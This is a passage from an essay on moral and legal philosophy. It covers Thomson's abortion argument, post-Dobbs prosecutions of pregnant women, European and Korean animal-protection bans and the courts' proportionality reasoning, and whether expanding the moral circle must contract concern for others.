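Greasley shows that this principle permits too much. Suppose I have no duty to give you everything in my bank account to save you from dying of cold on the street. It doesn't follow that I may kill you to stop you from taking the money by force.

Her example is a strong objection to Boonin's principle but a weaker one to Thomson's argument, because Thomson says that you kill the violinist when you unplug yourself. Thomson relies on the judgment that you may do it anyway. A critic who shares that judgment has to find some other difference between the violinist and the fetus.

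The philosopher Christopher Kaczor, whose objections appear in course notes from Pomona College, argues that the fetus has a right to bodily integrity too, so the two rights are at best equal. He also reverses the violinist example by imagining that the violinist wants to disconnect from you, which would kill you, because he finds the person in the next bed more congenial. Kaczor says that if this would be wrong, so would disconnecting yourself from him. But the violinist is the one using your kidneys, so you would be freeing yourself from a burden he imposes, while he would be killing you for better company. Kaczor's point about bodily integrity is stronger, at least against abortion methods that cut into the fetus.

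Some defenders of abortion accept that it kills a person and justify it as self-defence. Thomson imagines you trapped in a tiny house with a rapidly growing child who will soon crush you against the wall. The child is innocent, but you may save yourself. This makes a good case for abortion when pregnancy threatens the woman's life. The argument is harder to extend to ordinary pregnancies, because self-defence must be proportionate to the threat.

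Some philosophers would let a pregnant woman defend herself but forbid a doctor to choose between two innocent people. Thomson thinks this neutrality is false. If Jones has taken Smith's coat and both men need it to avoid freezing, a bystander who refuses to choose between them is not being impartial. She thinks a woman owns her body at least as securely as Smith owns his coat.

### What parents owe

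Unlike the violinist in Thomson's analogy, who is a stranger, the fetus is the woman's own child. Thomson answers that parents have a special responsibility for a child only if they have taken it on, for instance by bringing the baby home from hospital. This is hard to accept, because the law makes a father support a child he never wanted, and few people think he owes the child nothing until he accepts responsibility.

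Opponents of abortion can make their best case here. Suppose a blizzard traps a woman in a cabin with her newborn baby. She had planned to give him up for adoption and has never agreed to look after him, but her milk is the only food for him. Most people would say she must feed him. If they are right, a child can have a claim to use his mother's body even though she never granted it. Opponents can add that pregnancy ends after nine months, whereas an aborted fetus loses its whole life.

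A defender of abortion can accept the duty to breastfeed and still deny a duty to stay pregnant. A few days of nursing is closer to the single hour in Thomson's violinist case than to nine months of pregnancy followed by labour or surgery. American law does not make a father give his dying child a kidney, or even bone marrow, although he helped create the child. It also doesn't let surgeons take organs from a dead man who refused to donate them. If the law compels a woman to stay pregnant, it therefore requires far more of her body than it does of any other parent's.

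Both sides rely on comparisons that may not fit pregnancy. Little argues that people developed their usual moral concepts for physically separate individuals, while pregnancy intertwines two bodies. Greasley similarly doubts that any version of the McFall case could capture everything that matters about pregnancy, including its place in human life and the unequal burden it puts on women. Thomson shows that a woman doesn't have to stay pregnant merely because the fetus is a person, but leaves open whether another argument could establish that duty.

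### What personhood would still forbid

Even if Thomson is right, recognising embryos and fetuses as persons would take away many permissions. A frozen embryo isn't using anyone's body, so a scientist who destroys it for research can't say she is only withdrawing her support. The case of fertility patients who pay to store spare embryos is less clear. They might say they have no duty to pay for liquid nitrogen for ever, but they could hardly ask the clinic to destroy the embryos if someone else offered to keep them.

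Thomson also denies that a woman has a right to the fetus's death. If the violinist survives when you unplug yourself, you may not then slit his throat. So once a fetus can live outside the womb, her argument supports removing it alive. Greasley points out that artificial wombs could make this possible much earlier in pregnancy. If doctors could transfer a ten-week embryo to a machine, a woman who wanted to avoid becoming a mother would need a different argument.

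Recognizing a fetus as a person would also mean forbidding other people to attack it. Boonin thinks this is consistent with legal abortion, since a robber who shoots McFall dead murders him even though Shimp may refuse to give him marrow.

A harder case is a woman who means to give birth but drinks heavily or takes drugs. Most American prosecutions of pregnant women concern this kind of conduct. Thomson's argument permits her to withdraw her body from the fetus, but it does not obviously permit her to injure a child who will live with the injury. She might therefore be permitted to end the pregnancy but not to harm the fetus while she continues it, which would be odd but not contradictory.

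### Whether legal abortion narrows the circle

People who argue online about Singer's expanding circle disagree about where abortion belongs. Some compare it to slavery. They say that in both cases a powerful group benefits at terrible cost to another group, which has no political representation. The powerful group claims that the others aren't really people because they lack certain mental capacities or feel less pain, and it tells objectors that they may abstain but mustn't stop anyone else. On this view, a society that legalises abortion narrows its moral circle.

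Others see legal abortion as part of the same progress as votes for women, because it gives women control over their own bodies. Some of them concede that it literally narrows the circle of beings who count. But they think the freedom at stake is more fundamental than the freedom to eat meat, since a woman who loses it may have to give birth to a child and be responsible for it.

The comparison with slavery shows that people have used similar arguments before, but not that the arguments are wrong in this case. Slaveholders made false claims about the minds of the people they enslaved, but it is true that an early fetus can't think or feel. A newborn baby can't reason or make plans either, though, so anyone who excludes the fetus for lacking those abilities has to explain why the baby counts. Singer draws the line at sentience, which excludes an early fetus and may include a late one.

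The two sides are also arguing about different things. The first is concerned with standing, but legal abortion withdraws standing only if the fetus had it and the law now denies it. A legislature that agreed with Thomson could recognise the fetus as a person and still permit abortion. The other side is concerned mainly with women's permissions, and perhaps with their moral weight, since it thinks a ban treats a woman's interests as less important than a man's. A rule that standing may only expand can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree about who has standing.

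### Dobbs and the Alabama embryos

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion. As Greasley notes, Justice Blackmun wrote that this right would fail if the Constitution recognised the fetus as a person. He thus accepted the inference Thomson had criticised two years earlier. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the court overturned *Roe* and left the states to decide whether to permit abortion. It did not rule that a fetus is a person.

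The Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026) counts thirteen states that have since enacted near-total bans, including South Carolina, which bans abortion after six weeks. Most state abortion laws punish providers, not the women who have abortions. KFF's *Abortion Trends Before and After Dobbs* (2026) reports that the national total rose despite the bans, from 1.05 million abortions in 2023 to 1.13 million in 2025. Many women travel to another state or receive pills by post. So the bans removed a legal permission without lowering the national total, though that total doesn't measure how many women wanted an abortion and could not get one.

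In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos are children under the state's wrongful death law. A patient had wandered into the storage area of a fertility clinic in Mobile, picked up several embryos and dropped them. The couples who had hoped to use those embryos sued, and the ruling allowed them to seek damages for the death of a child. Several clinics then stopped offering IVF for fear of similar lawsuits, so other couples lost access to treatment. Less than three weeks later, the legislature gave IVF providers and patients immunity, which removed most of the consequences of the embryos' legal status without changing the status itself.

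A case in Georgia the following year showed how uncertain those consequences can be. Georgia law counts a fetus as a natural person. In February 2025, doctors in Atlanta declared Adriana Smith, a nurse in early pregnancy, brain-dead. Her family said the hospital had told them that the state's abortion law required it to keep her body functioning. The attorney general's office said the law did not require this. Doctors delivered her son in June. A dead woman can't have a duty to stay pregnant, but her family said the hospital had given them no say in whether to end her treatment.

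### Prosecutions of pregnant women

The best figures on prosecutions come from Pregnancy Justice, a group that supports abortion rights, and researchers at the universities of Tennessee and South Carolina. They found 902 women who faced 955 charges over their conduct in pregnancy during the three years after *Dobbs*, according to the Kansas Press Association. Of these charges, 876 were for child abuse, neglect or endangerment, mostly over drug use. Only 13 of the allegations concerned getting, seeking or researching an abortion.

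Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025) explains that the researchers find cases through people who contact the group, press and web searches, and public records requests. They rely on charging documents and police reports, which record what prosecutors alleged and not what the women did. The totals are minimums because the researchers keep finding older cases. For the same reason, the 490 cases added since the two-year count of 412 were not necessarily all charged in the third year. South Carolina's figure alone rose from the 62 that Pregnancy Justice first announced to 381, and some of the additional cases may date from earlier years.

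Three of the researchers, Bach, Wasilczuk and Hutchens (2026), say in *What's Dobbs Got to Do with It?* that, in a technical legal sense, *Dobbs* is not to blame for these prosecutions. Researchers have documented more than 2,200 such cases since 1973, and prosecutors brought only one of the 412 under a criminal abortion law. Most of the others depended on treating the fetus as a possible victim of ordinary crimes such as child neglect. The highest criminal or civil courts accepted that idea in South Carolina in 1997, Alabama in 2013 and Oklahoma in 2020, and those three states account for 807 of the 902 women.

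*Dobbs* may have made prosecutors more willing to charge women who lose a pregnancy or a newborn. Bach and colleagues found 31 such cases in the first two years after the decision, about 15 a year, up from an average of 7.5 a year between 2006 and 2022. They had more money and better methods than earlier researchers, which could explain the increase. But newspapers covered about nine in ten of these cases in both periods, so earlier researchers probably didn't miss many. Closer press attention after *Dobbs* could also explain the increase.

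Supporters say the prosecutions protect children. This is a serious point even for someone who accepts Thomson's argument, since a child may have to live with the effects of a drug his mother took. The details of the two-year figures weaken it. In 378 of 441 charges, prosecutors did not have to prove that the woman had harmed the fetus or baby. In 264 of 412 cases, information used against the woman came from a medical setting, which gives pregnant women who use drugs a reason to avoid doctors. Prosecutors or police also cited a lack of prenatal care as evidence in 29 cases. More than three-quarters of the women were poor.

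Many legislatures have recognised the fetus as a victim without wanting to punish the pregnant woman. Thirty-eight states have some form of fetal homicide law, and most of these laws exempt her. The anti-abortion movement has usually described her as a second victim, misled by abortion providers. But prosecutors can often still charge her. Alabama's homicide law exempts a woman "with respect to her unborn child", yet prosecutors there charged six women with chemical endangerment resulting in death, a felony of the highest class, after their pregnancies ended. Utah's exemption doesn't cover intentional acts, and prosecutors there charged a woman with attempted homicide after she allegedly starved herself, drank heavily and drove recklessly to end her pregnancy.

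Nevada is the only state whose abortion law expressly lets the state prosecute a woman for ending her own pregnancy. In October 2026, one of its counties paid $1.6 million to settle a claim by a woman who had pleaded guilty to manslaughter under that law after a miscarriage. A court had thrown out her conviction in 2021 because her lawyer had represented her inadequately. Several states, including California, Colorado and Minnesota, have passed laws since 2022 to protect women from penalties for what they do while pregnant.

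Other legislators want to remove the exemptions. In the past two years, lawmakers in about a dozen states have introduced bills to punish women who have abortions. In 2026 a South Carolina Senate committee approved a bill with a penalty of up to two years in prison, but it went no further. The campaigners behind such bills, who call themselves abortion abolitionists, argue that if a fetus is a person, the law should treat a woman who has an abortion like anyone else who arranges a killing.

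Eric Scheidler, who leads the Pro-Life Action League, also believes that abortion is a grave wrong, but he thinks the state could not prosecute women for it without becoming a "police state", because it would have to investigate every miscarriage as a possible homicide. Even among women who have never miscarried before, about 11 per cent of pregnancies end in miscarriage. T. Russell Hunter, an abolitionist from Oklahoma, admits that such investigations would be hard on grieving women, but blames the people who would break the law.

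## Animal protection and traditional practices

Disputes about animals are often narrower than the abortion dispute, in which the two sides disagree about whether a fetus has moral standing at all. Hardly any hunter or slaughterer says that an animal's pain counts for nothing, so these disputes are mostly about moral weight, such as how much a sheep's pain in its last minute counts against a religious duty, or a fox's pain against a day's sport.

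In each of these four conflicts, legislators restricted something that people had done for generations.

| Law | What it forbids | Who lost a permission | Protected liberty? | What softened the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders 2017, Wallonia 2018 | Slaughter without stunning | Jewish and Muslim slaughterers | Yes, freedom of religion | Delay, a substitute method, imports |
| England and Wales 2004 | Hunting wild mammals with dogs | Hunts and landowners | Only property | Exemptions, trail hunting |
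| South Korea 2024 | Breeding, killing and selling dogs for food | Farmers, butchers, restaurants | Legislators recognised a lost livelihood | Delay, payments |
| European Union 2009 | Selling seal products | Sealers and traders | Judges found no right to a market | Exemption for Inuit hunts |

### Slaughter without stunning in Belgium

Slaughterhouses normally stun animals unconscious before cutting their throats. Jewish slaughter (*shehita*) and Islamic slaughter (*dhabihah*) require the animal to be healthy and to die by bleeding, and many believers think stunning breaks this rule. A Belgian law of 1986 made stunning compulsory but exempted religious slaughter. After the regions took over animal welfare in 2014, Flanders and Wallonia repealed the exemption. Like the Welsh assembly, they created a ban by removing an exemption. In Flanders, breaking the ban can lead to up to five years in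 prison.

In place of slaughter without stunning, both regions offered believers reversible stunning, from which the animal would recover if nobody cut its throat. An electric current can stun sheep this way. The method was not yet practicable for cattle, so Flanders lets slaughterers stun them immediately after the cut. Believers disagree about whether reversible stunning satisfies their rites, and the Jewish applicants who challenged the ban said that any stunning makes the meat unkosher.

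Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the challenge to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020) that member states may require reversible stunning. The Constitutional Court then upheld the bans. Muslim organisations and individual Muslims and Jews took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, but lost again in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024).

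### The proportionality test

Both European courts used a test called *proportionality*, a series of questions about whether a government may restrict a right. The Strasbourg judges answered them as follows.

1. Does the law interfere with a protected right? The Belgian government said no, because the ban affected only one detail of the rite. The judges replied that courts can't decide which details of a religion matter. These applicants seriously believed that the animal must be conscious, so the ban interfered with their freedom of religion.
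2. Does the interference have a clear basis in law? It did, and nobody disputed this.
3. Does it serve a permitted aim? The European Convention on Human Rights lists the aims that can justify restricting religious practice, and animal welfare isn't among them. The judges decided, for the first time, that it can come under "public morals", which is on the list.
4. Does the measure help to achieve the aim? The judges accepted a scientific consensus that stunning before the cut is the best way to reduce an animal's suffering when it dies.
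5. Would a milder measure have been enough? The legislators had concluded that it would not, and the judges saw no serious evidence against them.
6. Is the balance fair? The judges said that it was, because the regions had consulted widely, debated religious freedom at length and offered the substitute.

The applicants objected strongly to the third answer. They said the Convention gives rights only to people, so the judges were letting one part of the population impose its feelings about animals on another. The judges answered that morals change, and that they could take animal suffering into account even under a convention for human beings. They cited the large majorities for the bans. In the Flemish parliament, 88 members voted in favour, one abstained and nobody voted against.

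The judges said they were not weighing two rights of equal value, since the sheep has no claim under the Convention. Under their reasoning, the sheep's pain mattered legally because many people in Flanders and Wallonia think it matters, which is odd because the sheep would suffer just as much if they didn't. EU law is more direct, since it recognises animal welfare as an aim in its own right.

The fifth question is easier for a government to pass than it looks. The Flemish legislators said they wanted to eliminate all avoidable suffering, and no measure milder than a ban does that. If they had only wanted to reduce suffering, they could have let slaughterers stun every animal just after the cut, which shortens the time it is conscious. A legislature that describes its aim ambitiously enough can nearly always show that it needed a ban. Three of the seven judges, Koskelo, Kūris and Yüksel,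 thought the court shouldn't have asked this question so strictly. For them, the issue was whether the legislature had struck a balance within the discretion the court allows states, known as the *margin of appreciation*.

The final question depends most on judgment. Applying the same test, Belgium's Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, told legislators in 2006 and again in 2017 that ending the exemption would restrict religion disproportionately. In Strasbourg, Judge Yüksel's colleagues looked mainly at how carefully others had weighed the competing interests. She agreed with the result but wanted them to examine the balance itself more closely.

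Courts also disagreed about how to treat imports. The Strasbourg judges noted that believers could still buy meat from places that allow slaughter without stunning, and that the applicants had not shown it was harder to get. The Constitutional Court thought other countries' rules should not be considered, since Belgian legislators don't control them. The Muslim applicants said relying on imports made halal meat scarcer and more expensive. Imports do make the ban less of a burden, but only because sheep elsewhere are still slaughtered without stunning.

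Brussels, the third region, has kept the exemption. Lhuillier (2026), in *Code du bien-être animal*, reports that a committee had still not discussed an animal welfare code for the region that a minister introduced in September 2023. In October 2026 the liberal MR party refused to put a text by the Flemish nationalist N-VA on the committee's agenda, according to Joinau (2026), in *Code du bien-être animal à Bruxelles*. The dispute may soon matter less in practice. The region's only slaughterhouse kills up to 30,000 animals a year without stunning, and Apelblat (2026), in *GAIA protests against slaughter without stunning in Brussels*, quotes the president of the animal welfare group GAIA as saying that it will close in 2027.

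### Hunting with dogs in England and Wales

The Hunting Act 2004 made it a crime to hunt wild mammals with dogs, punishable by a fine of up to £5,000. It exempts some hunting, such as that of rats and rabbits. Landowners could no longer legally hunt foxes this way on their own land or let others do so, and people who worked for hunts stood to lose some or all of their income.

Hunters and their supporters argued that the Hunting Act 2004 violated their rights to private life, assembly and property. In *R (on the application of Countryside Alliance and others) v Attorney General* (2007), five judges in the House of Lords rejected their case but disagreed about why.

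Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, thought the fox-hunting ban did not affect private life because hunting is a noisy, colourful and very public activity. The hunters compared themselves with the Saami reindeer herders of Norway and with Gypsies, whose way of life the Convention protects. Bingham answered that the Saami and Gypsies are distinct groups whose culture is part of their identity, while hunters often boast of coming from every class and occupation. Baroness Hale wrote that "there is no human right to be left alone to do as one likes".

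Two of the judges had more sympathy for the hunters. Lord Rodger compared hunting with mountaineering or playing the violin, which can be so central to someone's life that banning them would violate her right to a private life. He rejected the hunters' claim only because a hunt is also a public spectacle. Lord Brown wished that the Convention protected any pursuit central to a person's wellbeing, because otherwise a government could ban chess or dancing without having to justify it. But he thought that only the Strasbourg court could extend the right to cover such pursuits.

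The judges did agree that the ban interfered with some of the claimants' property, since they could no longer use their land, horses and hounds as before. A government can justify this kind of interference fairly easily by showing that it serves the general interest and strikes a fair balance. The judges thought Parliament had done so.

Lord Brown thought that whether the hunting ban was justified depended on which right it restricted. Hunts killed between 21,000 and 25,000 foxes a year, about a tenth of all fox deaths, while people shot perhaps 80,000. Hounds kill a fox quickly or lose it, but a bad shot can leave it to die slowly. Nobody could show that the ban reduced foxes' suffering overall, so the remaining justification was the moral view that people shouldn't cause suffering for sport. Brown accepted this as a good enough reason to restrict property, but he would have ruled the ban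 unjustified if private life had been at stake. Bingham thought the ban was justified either way, because Parliament had debated the question recently and at length.

The hunters then challenged both the Scottish ban and the English and Welsh ban at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Friend, the Countryside Alliance and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the judges unanimously found no violation of the Convention, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Fox Hunting and the Right to Private Life*.

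Parliament paid the hunters no compensation, but it left them a substitute, *trail hunting*, in which riders and hounds follow an artificial scent. The hunters called this an inferior sport, though the Court of Appeal noted in 2006 that more people than ever were turning out. Critics say trail hunts are often a cover for hunting foxes. In June 2026, as a government consultation on trail hunting was about to close, the Morning Star's *MP presents bill for full fox hunting ban* reported that more than 60 MPs and peers had called for "a meaningful ban". In October the government was still analysing the matter, according to ShootingUK's *Corvid trap review to report by April 2027* (2026). If it bans trail hunting, hunters will lose the activity that made the first ban easier to bear.

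### Two ways to lose in court

The Belgian believers and the English hunters both lost. The Strasbourg judges found that Belgium had restricted the believers' religious freedom, but for a good enough reason. The House of Lords held that the right to private life did not protect hunting, so Parliament had not restricted that right.

In the believers' case, the government had to produce evidence, explain why milder measures would fail and show that it had considered them. This is close to what Bentham demanded for every coercive law. When judges find that no right is at stake, the government does not have to give the losers any reasons in court. Bernard Williams thought that the winners in politics should be able to acknowledge what the losers have lost, and a judgment like the Belgian one does this better than a finding that no right is at stake.

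Hale gave a good reason not to treat every restriction this way. She argued that if judges count almost any activity as a protected right, they must also let governments override such rights more easily, which could weaken protection for the rights that matter most.

The House of Lords decided only that the freedom to hunt isn't important or private enough to count as a human right. This fits the limited version of the argument's fourth premise, on which only some liberties deserve special concern. The judges were not relying on moralized liberty. On Locke's view, hunters lose no liberty if hunting is wrong, but the judges refused to say whether it was, and Bingham called his colleagues' personal opinions irrelevant.

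### South Korea's dog meat law

In January 2024 South Korea's National Assembly voted by 208 to none, with two abstentions, to end the dog meat trade. The law bans breeding or slaughtering dogs for food and selling dog meat. Slaughter carries a sentence of up to three years in prison, and breeding or selling up to two. Eating dog meat is still legal, but diners will have nowhere to order it.

The trade had been in a legal grey area because dogs counted as livestock under one statute but were missing from the one that regulates slaughter and hygiene. In von Wright's terms, the farmers had something closer to a weak permission than an explicit one. The Assembly still treated the end of their business as a serious loss. It delayed the penalties for three years, until 7 February 2027, and required the government to help farmers, butchers and restaurant owners close down or change trades. As of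 December 2026, about two months of this period remain.

The government pays farmers for each dog they cut from their stock. The rate was 600,000 won (a little over $400) for those who closed in the first six months, and it falls in stages to 225,000 won for those who wait until the end. By August 2025 about seven in ten of the 1,537 registered farms had closed. Farmers' representatives had asked for much more money, and they complained to the Constitutional Court that the law violated farmers' freedom of occupation and property rights.

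Many of the dogs on farms when the law passed gained little from it. There were nearly half a million, and farmers could still sell them for meat during the transition. The law mostly protects dogs that breeders would otherwise have produced later.

### The Inuit exemption for seals

The European Union's 2009 seal regulation forbids businesses to sell seal products in the EU, because many Europeans object to the way hunters club or shoot the animals. It doesn't forbid killing seals. Its main exemption covers products from hunts that Inuit and other indigenous communities traditionally conduct and that contribute to their subsistence. The preamble describes the hunt as an integral part of Inuit culture and identity.

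Inuit organisations opposed the regulation even though it still allowed them to hunt and to sell their furs in Europe. The ban damaged the reputation of all sealskin, and few European customers ask whether a coat came from an Inuit hunter or a Canadian commercial fleet. The resulting loss of demand made the legal permission to sell less useful to Inuit hunters.

Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit in Canada, joined hunters and fur companies in challenging the EU's restrictions on selling seal products. In 2015 the Court of Justice rejected their property claim because the right to property doesn't protect mere commercial interests or opportunities. Like the hunters' claim to private life, the property claim failed before a court had to weigh it against the welfare of the animals.

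Canada and Norway had more success at the World Trade Organization. In 2014 its Appellate Body accepted that the EU could restrict trade to protect public morals, but found that the exemption discriminated unfairly because Greenland's Inuit hunters could use it easily while Canada's hardly could. The wording was also vague enough to cover hunts that looked largely commercial. In response, the EU tightened the exemption in 2015. The hunt must not be primarily commercial, and hunters must have due regard to animal welfare, though the rule also takes account of the community's way of life. The European Commission began a review of the seal rules in 2024.

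### What custom can justify

In 1800 *The Times* applauded the defeat of a bill against bull-baiting, and warned that any law that meddled with how a man used his time or property was tyranny. Bull-baiting was an old English custom, but hardly anyone now thinks that its age was a reason to keep it. Most moral philosophers would generalise that a custom's age can't justify the suffering it causes, because an animal suffers as much in the custom's five-hundredth year as in its first.

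Traditions give people things that matter, such as company, an income or a sense of who they are, but these would matter just as much in a practice that was thirty years old. A ban on dog farming may take more from a Korean farmer who borrowed money to build kennels in 2010 than from one who inherited them. A hunting ban takes very little from a man who follows the hounds once a year because his grandfather did, even if the hunt is ancient.

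Religious slaughter raises a different question, because the believer is defending a method she thinks God has commanded rather than a custom. Even people who don't share her belief can see that she faces a conflict the fox-hunter doesn't, since nobody thinks it is a sin not to hunt. For most of the year she can follow both God's command and Flemish law by giving up meat. But at the Feast of Sacrifice, a Muslim who believes he must have an animal killed without stunning has to arrange the sacrifice somewhere else.

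All this increases the loss without reducing the sheep's pain. Someone can sympathise with the believer and still think she shouldn't have the permission.

### Why minorities lose first

The Muslim applicants argued that if the Belgian regions really cared about animals, they would have looked at industrial meat production. Religious slaughter accounts for only a small share of the animals killed in Belgium.

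Much evidence supports this complaint. Apelblat reports that slaughterhouses stun about two-thirds of the EU's pigs with high concentrations of carbon dioxide. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2020 that the gas causes "pain, fear and respiratory distress", and that these are inherent in the method and cannot be prevented. Flanders followed the same authority's advice when it banned slaughter without stunning, but a spokesperson for the Flemish minister said in 2026 that there were no plans to phase out the gas. Stevenson (2026) writes in *Lifting the veil of 'humane slaughter' to reveal the hidden suffering* that just over half of the EU's broiler chickens go through electric water baths, for which workers hang them upside down by the legs while they are conscious.

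The applicants also pointed out that Belgium exempts hunters and anglers from the stunning rule. The Strasbourg judges replied that hunters kill wild animals in very different conditions. They relied on the EU's judges, who had added that hunting would become meaningless if people had to stun the animal first. But the Jewish applicants could say the same about *shehita*. GAIA gave a better reason for the distinction, arguing that people have a special responsibility for animals in their care. That could explain why Belgium is stricter with slaughterers than with hunters, but it makes the gassing of farmed pigs harder to defend.

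The complaint about double standards is much older than factory farming. When Thomas Erskine introduced a bill against cruelty to animals in 1809, an opponent said that members would be hypocrites if they punished cruelty but kept hunting, shooting and fishing. Lord Bingham, who tells this story in the House of Lords judgment, answered that Parliament has always dealt with whichever problem most troubled the majority at the time. Requiring reformers to abolish every cruelty at once would prevent them from abolishing any.

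This is a good defence of reforming one thing at a time, but it doesn't explain why reformers begin where they do. A majority can sincerely care about animals and still prefer reforms that burden other people. Banning carbon dioxide stunning would probably raise the price of everyone's bacon, whereas banning slaughter without stunning requires no sacrifice from most Flemish voters. Surveys before the Korean vote found that most people did not eat dog and did not intend to, and the Assembly's ban did not cover pigs.

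Some of these minorities are neither poor nor marginal. Some fox-hunters own a great deal of land, and Lord Brown worried that a majority might ban a pastime out of jealousy towards a wealthy elite. Minorities also win sometimes. According to Apelblat, some of the Brussels politicians who oppose a ban on slaughter without stunning fear a backlash from voters. Whether a minority is allowed to keep its practice may depend on how many votes it has, which is a poor guide to how much the practice matters or how much the animals suffer.

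This unfairness gives legislators a reason to change the majority's practices too, but not necessarily to leave the minority's alone. The Dutch Party for the Animals is trying to do this with a bill that would ban water-bath stunning of poultry, carbon dioxide stunning and all slaughter without stunning (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Animal rights party renews bill to ban cruel slaughter methods*). Jewish and Muslim believers would still lose something that other people would not, since secular shoppers have no religious objection to other stunning methods. But believers could no longer say that only they had to make sacrifices under the law.

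### Who pays for an exemption

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that if a practice is harmful enough to justify a ban, the ban should usually apply to everyone, and if it isn't, the government should leave everyone free to do it. On this view, a legislature that forbids slaughter without stunning but exempts religious believers should usually have either applied the ban to everyone or not passed it.

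A defender of exemptions can reply that the same harm may be justified for one person and not for another. Killing a seal causes roughly the same pain whoever does it, but an Inuit family in a place where almost nothing grows may need the meat and the money, while a fashion company only wants another kind of fur. Weighing the same harm against these different needs can give different answers without inconsistency. Barry accepted that exemptions may sometimes be sensible in practice, and his argument is strongest against exemptions that rest on identity alone.

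If need justifies the Inuit exemption, the exemption should cover other people with the same need. A poor fisherman in Newfoundland who isn't indigenous may depend on seals as much as some Inuit hunters do, yet he can't sell the skins in Europe. The EU could answer that indigenous peoples have a special claim to keep their way of life, after governments spent generations trying to destroy it. That history is a serious reason for other people to make sacrifices for them, but it is less clear why it would justify killing seals, which had no part in it.

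Paula Casal raised this problem in a 2003 article, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?* People often discuss exemptions as if they involved only the majority and the minority, although it is the animals that are harmed. The EU more or less admitted this when it amended its seal rules in 2015. In the preamble, it acknowledged that Inuit hunters, like other sealers, can't consistently kill seals humanely, and asked them to reduce the suffering as far as possible.

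Legislators can also make the loss of a permission easier to bear while limiting the harm to animals. A substitute such as reversible stunning spares the animal most of the pain, though it helps only those believers who accept it. Delaying a ban lets the harm continue, but only for a limited time. Flanders gave slaughterers about eighteen months to adapt, and Korea gave its dog farmers three years. Taxpayer-funded compensation can replace a farmer's income, but it cannot let an observant Jew eat meat that he believes God forbids.

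Korea can compensate dog farmers for changing the rules without conceding that they had a right to the trade, although compensation may seem to concede this. The government had tolerated the trade for decades, and farmers had built kennels expecting that to continue. These payments are easier to defend than the ones Britain made when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Britain paid £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved, which many now find shameful.

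## Whether an expand-only rule can be stated consistently

When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, slaveholders lost legal permissions, such as permission to make people work without pay. They also lost their legal claims to the labour and obedience of the people they had enslaved. But they kept their moral standing. Their pain still mattered, and Parliament cared enough about their welfare to compensate them.

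So whether abolition broke the rule that moral concern may expand but never contract depends on what the rule protects. Neither Lecky nor Singer wrote down such a rule in exact terms, and any precise version is a reconstruction. Its supporters might mean at least three things:

- The *standing rule* says that a society may not withdraw moral standing from any being that has it.
- The *claims rule* says that a society may not withdraw any claim it has recognised.
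- The *claims-and-permissions rule* says that a society may not withdraw any claim or any permission it has recognised.

The argument from liberty depends on its fifth step, that every expansion of moral concern is also a contraction. This step has a problem whichever rule we choose.

### Losing a permission without counting for less

Suppose the fourth premise is true, and morality should care about every liberty, including a mother's liberty to smack her two-year-old. Suppose also that her relief when a smack ends a tantrum is worth 3 and the child's pain is worth 5. If the law gives his interests half the weight of hers, his pain counts for 2.5, which is less than her relief, so she may smack him. If the law later gives them full weight, his pain counts for 5, and she may no longer smack him.

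She lost a permission because her son's interests came to count for more. Her own relief counted for 3 both times. Similarly, a voter whose side loses an election has still had her vote counted.

To get from the fourth premise to the fifth step, a supporter of the argument needs a different measure of concern, which could be each being's share of a total. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only beings who count, and each has a weight of 1, so each has half of the total. If Cara joins with a weight of 1, the total rises to 3 and Ann's share falls to a third. By this measure, every expansion is a contraction for those already included. But Ann's weight is still 1, and her interests still count as much as Ben's.

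Shares can become very small if there are enough newcomers. There are about 8 billion people and well over 20 billion chickens. If a chicken had the same weight as a person, humanity's share of the two groups' combined weight would be less than 30 per cent. If a chicken had a hundredth of a person's weight, humanity's share would be about 97 per cent.

A smaller share matters when people have to divide something scarce. If Ann, Ben and Cara have equal needs and £60 to share for medicine, Ann gets £20 instead of the £30 she would get without Cara. But restraint isn't scarce in this way, because Ben can refrain from hitting Cara without making Ann any less safe. Bans on smacking, fox-hunting and boiling conscious lobsters all require restraint. So measuring concern by shares suits disputes about aid budgets better than the disputes about new prohibitions that the argument was meant to explain.

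### Whether people have a fixed amount of concern

The fifth step could still have a psychological version. If people's concern is limited, persuading them to care about hens might make them care less about their neighbours.

A well-known set of surveys seems to support the idea that moral concern is limited, but it can't show this because the researchers fixed the amount people could give. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019), Waytz, Iyer and colleagues gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" each to divide among sixteen groups, from immediate family to "all things in existence". More conservative people tended to give more units to humans (a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But with a fixed total, a unit given to plants couldn't also go to a cousin, so the task only shows how people divide a limited number of units.

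Waytz and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another study, in which 263 people could give as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger proportion to humans, though the correlation fell to 0.14. Political views were not significantly related to the total people gave, or to the amounts they gave to humans or to nonhumans. These amounts are hard to interpret because the totals ranged from 10 units to 10⁵³, and someone who writes down an enormous number may not care more than someone who writes down ten.

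The people with the fixed budget also clicked on a diagram of rings to show how far their concern extended. *Moral circles* (2024), a reanalysis of the data, quotes the instructions, which said that choosing a ring included all the rings inside it, so someone who clicked on "all mammals" was including her family as well. Liberals tended to click further out, and the resulting heatmap spread widely online. It doesn't show that liberals care more about distant creatures than about their own families, but it's easy to misread that way, partly because the published caption describes it as showing "highest moral allocation".

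Later studies let people rate each group separately. In one, reported by PsyPost, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults scored each group from 0 (outside their moral boundary) to 3 (in their inner circle). Concern for distant beings did not reduce concern for close ones. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) similarly found no consistent evidence that people value nature at the expense of humans, although at least a quarter of participants valued nature more. These ratings have the opposite weakness to the fixed budget, because participants can give every group a 3 without lowering any other score.

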